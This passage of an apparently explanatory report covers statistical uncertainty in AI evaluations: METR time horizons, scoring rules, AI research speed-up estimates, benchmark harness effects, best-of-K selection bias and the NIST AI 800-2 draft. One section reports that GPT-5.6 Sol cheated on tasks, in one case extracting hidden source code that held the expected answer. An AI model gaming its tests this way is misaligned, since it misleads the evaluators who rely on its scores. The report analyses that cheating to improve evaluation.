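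METR estimated this bias with SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds more noise to the task lengths, recalculates the horizon, and extends the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the horizon by about 57% on the fitted trend. Dividing 12 hours by 1.57 gives an adjusted horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. But the effect of the added noise ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the adjustment is very rough.

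METR concludes that reasonable alternative modelling choices generally give results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of error. Random error here is still larger than the effect of any single modelling choice, mainly because there are so few long tasks.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation from the bootstrap that METR runs separately for each model. All models attempt the same tasks, so errors from the choice of tasks partly cancel in the ratio of two horizons. Evaluators would have to resample the same task families for both models to measure how much these errors cancel. Overlapping intervals for single models are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

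Equal ratios between time horizons may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing the horizons with diagnostic plots, which would show readers where the scale is uneven.

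### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

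| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The scoring rule changed the result by a factor of about 24. Sampling error was also large, since the first interval spans a factor of 8 and the second almost 900. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50%.

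Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves a task without cheating. This may understate its ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Dropping the attempts that involve cheating treats them as missing by chance, which is wrong if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means, but a passing score obtained by reading the answer is little evidence that the model can do the work.

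More attempts at the same tasks would not settle which rule to use. If a company had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would be below it under the standard rule and far above it under the most generous one. The company would have to choose the rule before seeing the results. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so changing either could change the horizon as well.

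METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but the intervals above do not describe its uncertainty, which is a matter of judgement.

### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

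In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did worse on work that requires judgement than on programming. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

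Long tasks reduce the error at the upper end of the curve, but open-ended tasks change what the score measures. Figures from OpenAI suggest how much the time horizon depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. METR's standard rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of more than 11 hours in June, and the agents in October were probably no weaker.

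The two numbers come from different models and use different definitions of success, so the gap between them is only a rough indication. Even within OpenAI's research, the agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An interval computed by resampling METR's tasks does not account for such differences.

### A speed-up close to a limit

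*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, early November 2026) does include judgement in its stated uncertainty. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times, calculated from Anthropic's benchmark index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's wider overall range, from 1.3 to 3. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the speed-up, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If both ranges are 95% intervals, the added uncertainty (a Type B component in metrology) has a standard deviation of about 0.14 on a logarithmic scale, almost as large as the statistical part's 0.16.

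Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set itself a limit at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. With a best estimate of 1.9 and METR's wider range, the chance that the true speed-up is above 2 is roughly 40%. It also matters whether the estimate covers the total speed-up or only the part due to AI. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7, which is below the limit. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as reading the same report to mean that Anthropic has probably already crossed the limit.

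The estimate also depends on which models the trend includes. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of about 1.7, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Readers cannot easily check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Neighbours on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard calculates intervals from repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses (Gringras calls them scaffolds). The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, but Messing's intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and harness, separate none.

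Some models do better with one harness and others with another, and this interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The difference between two models includes two independent interactions, which together contribute a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points. Even with unlimited tasks, a lead measured under a single harness would have a 95% interval of almost 10 points either way.

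The leaderboard's intervals can still support a narrower claim, that one model beats another on these 89 tasks under this harness. A company that uses the same harness for similar work might care mainly about that comparison. Messing's result also applies only to models next to each other in the ranking. If 16 gaps average 3 points each, the first and last models differ by 48 points, far more than the harness is likely to explain.

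### Publishing the best of several scores

Developers often test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose K versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. The errors average zero over all the versions, but the version with the most favourable error wins. The expected bias of the published score is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

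where the Z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For an unsafe rate, the lowest score wins and the bias is downwards. The table assumes a true rate of 10% and 1,000 items per version, so σ is 0.95 points:

| Versions tested | Expected maximum | Published rate too low by | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.1 points | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 points | 78% |
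| 27 | 2.00 | 1.9 points | 50% |

Selecting the best-scoring version has turned random error into systematic error. An error that all the versions share, such as a judge's general leniency, doesn't affect which version is selected, so it adds nothing to this bias, but it remains in the published score.

Messing applies the formula to Chatbot Arena, where earlier research documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the top score. He calculates how many Elo points, the site's rating unit, a developer could expect to gain from choosing the best of 27 equally good variants:

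| Scoring method | Median of 163 votes per model | 3,464 votes per model (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge, one wording | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judges and five wordings | 32 points | 7 points |

A gain of 56 points means winning about 58% of matches against an equally good model instead of 50%. With human voting, collecting about 21 times as many votes cuts the gain by a factor of 4.6, as the square-root rule predicts, but with one judge and one wording it cuts the gain by only about a quarter. That smaller drop implies that about 20 points of each variant's standard deviation come from the judge and the wording, and extra votes do not reduce this part. Averaging over either judges or wordings alone lowers the gain on the smaller sample to 46 points.

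These are the gains expected from luck alone. Real variants also differ in quality, and testing 27 and releasing the best is ordinary development. The problem is publishing the score used to choose it. Testing the winner again on fresh prompts removes the bias from item sampling. But if the developer keeps the same judge and template, the new score still includes any luck in how well they suited the winner. A report should state how many versions the developer tested and, ideally, give a score from a judge that wasn't used in the selection.

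### One unsafe rate, reported in full

Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance that its unsafe rate exceeds 10% is below 5%. It fixed this rule in advance and tested one version. A complete report could contain the following (all figures are invented):

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of responses that trained annotators would label unsafe under the company's written policy, for harmful requests in single English messages, in any ordinary phrasing, at default settings |
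| Data | 2,500 requests drawn at random from a larger collection, all in one template, with one response each |
| Raw score | The judge flagged 271 responses, or 10.8% |
| Correction | PPI++ with human labels for a random 500 responses; corrected rate 7.5% |
| Random part | Standard error of 1.0 points from the sampling of items and human labels |
| Shared part | Template, 1.5 points, from a pilot with four templates; annotators' reading of the policy, 0.8 points, from a second panel |
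| Total | Standard error of 2.0 points; 95% interval from 3.7% to 11.3% |
| Left out | Other languages, longer conversations, automated attacks, and harms missing from the collection |

People reviewed 500 responses for the correction and found 39 of them unsafe, or 7.8%. The judge flagged 11.4% of those 500 and 10.7% of the other 2,000 as unsafe. With a weight λ of 0.42, the corrected rate is 7.8 + 0.42 × (10.7 − 11.4), or 7.5%.

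The decision depends on how much of this analysis the company uses. The raw score is above the limit. If the company uses the corrected rate with only the random error, the interval is 5.6% to 9.4% and the chance of being above the limit is about 0.5%, so it would release the model. If it also includes the shared error, that chance rises to about 10% and it must wait.

Having people label all 2,500 responses would reduce the chance of exceeding the limit only to about 8%, because the template would still contribute 1.5 points of uncertainty. Dividing the same requests equally among four templates would halve that contribution. If the estimate stayed at 7.5%, the chance would then be about 4%, and the company could release the model.

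The shared part is the least certain entry, because a standard deviation estimated from four templates is itself uncertain by about 42%. Changing the 1.5 points by that much in either direction moves the 10% chance to between 5% and 16%, and the company should report this range with the decision. It should also state the omissions separately, since no figure in the table covers them. If users often send requests in languages other than English, an estimate for English does not show that the model meets a limit for all users.

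### The NIST draft

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is the closest thing to an official standard for such reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for planning and running automated benchmark tests, and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March.

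Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations for the last stage. The practice on statistical analysis lists two sources of variation, the model's random choice of words and the choice of test items. According to the draft, the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which may also introduce random or systematic variation. The draft also recommends that evaluators share details of the evaluation, consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and qualify their claims.

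In the invented report, the draft's two sources fall within the random part, which makes up only about a quarter of the variance. An evaluator could calculate an interval from 5.6% to 9.4%, mention the template as a factor outside the analysis, and apparently still follow the draft. A reader would learn that the template might matter but not that it could change the decision. In other respects, the draft calls for more than the invented report provides. The table has no results for individual items and no transcripts, whose release the draft describes as an emerging practice. With both, outside researchers could apply another judge or scoring rule.

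The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They recommend running every task several times and varying the wording of prompts, the data formats and the technical conditions. They also found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service test. These errors made agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. Repeated runs cannot reveal such errors because every run uses the same key.

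NIST has since published another evaluation draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI (2026) announced in August. It is a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own AI tests, and it does not replace AI 800-2.
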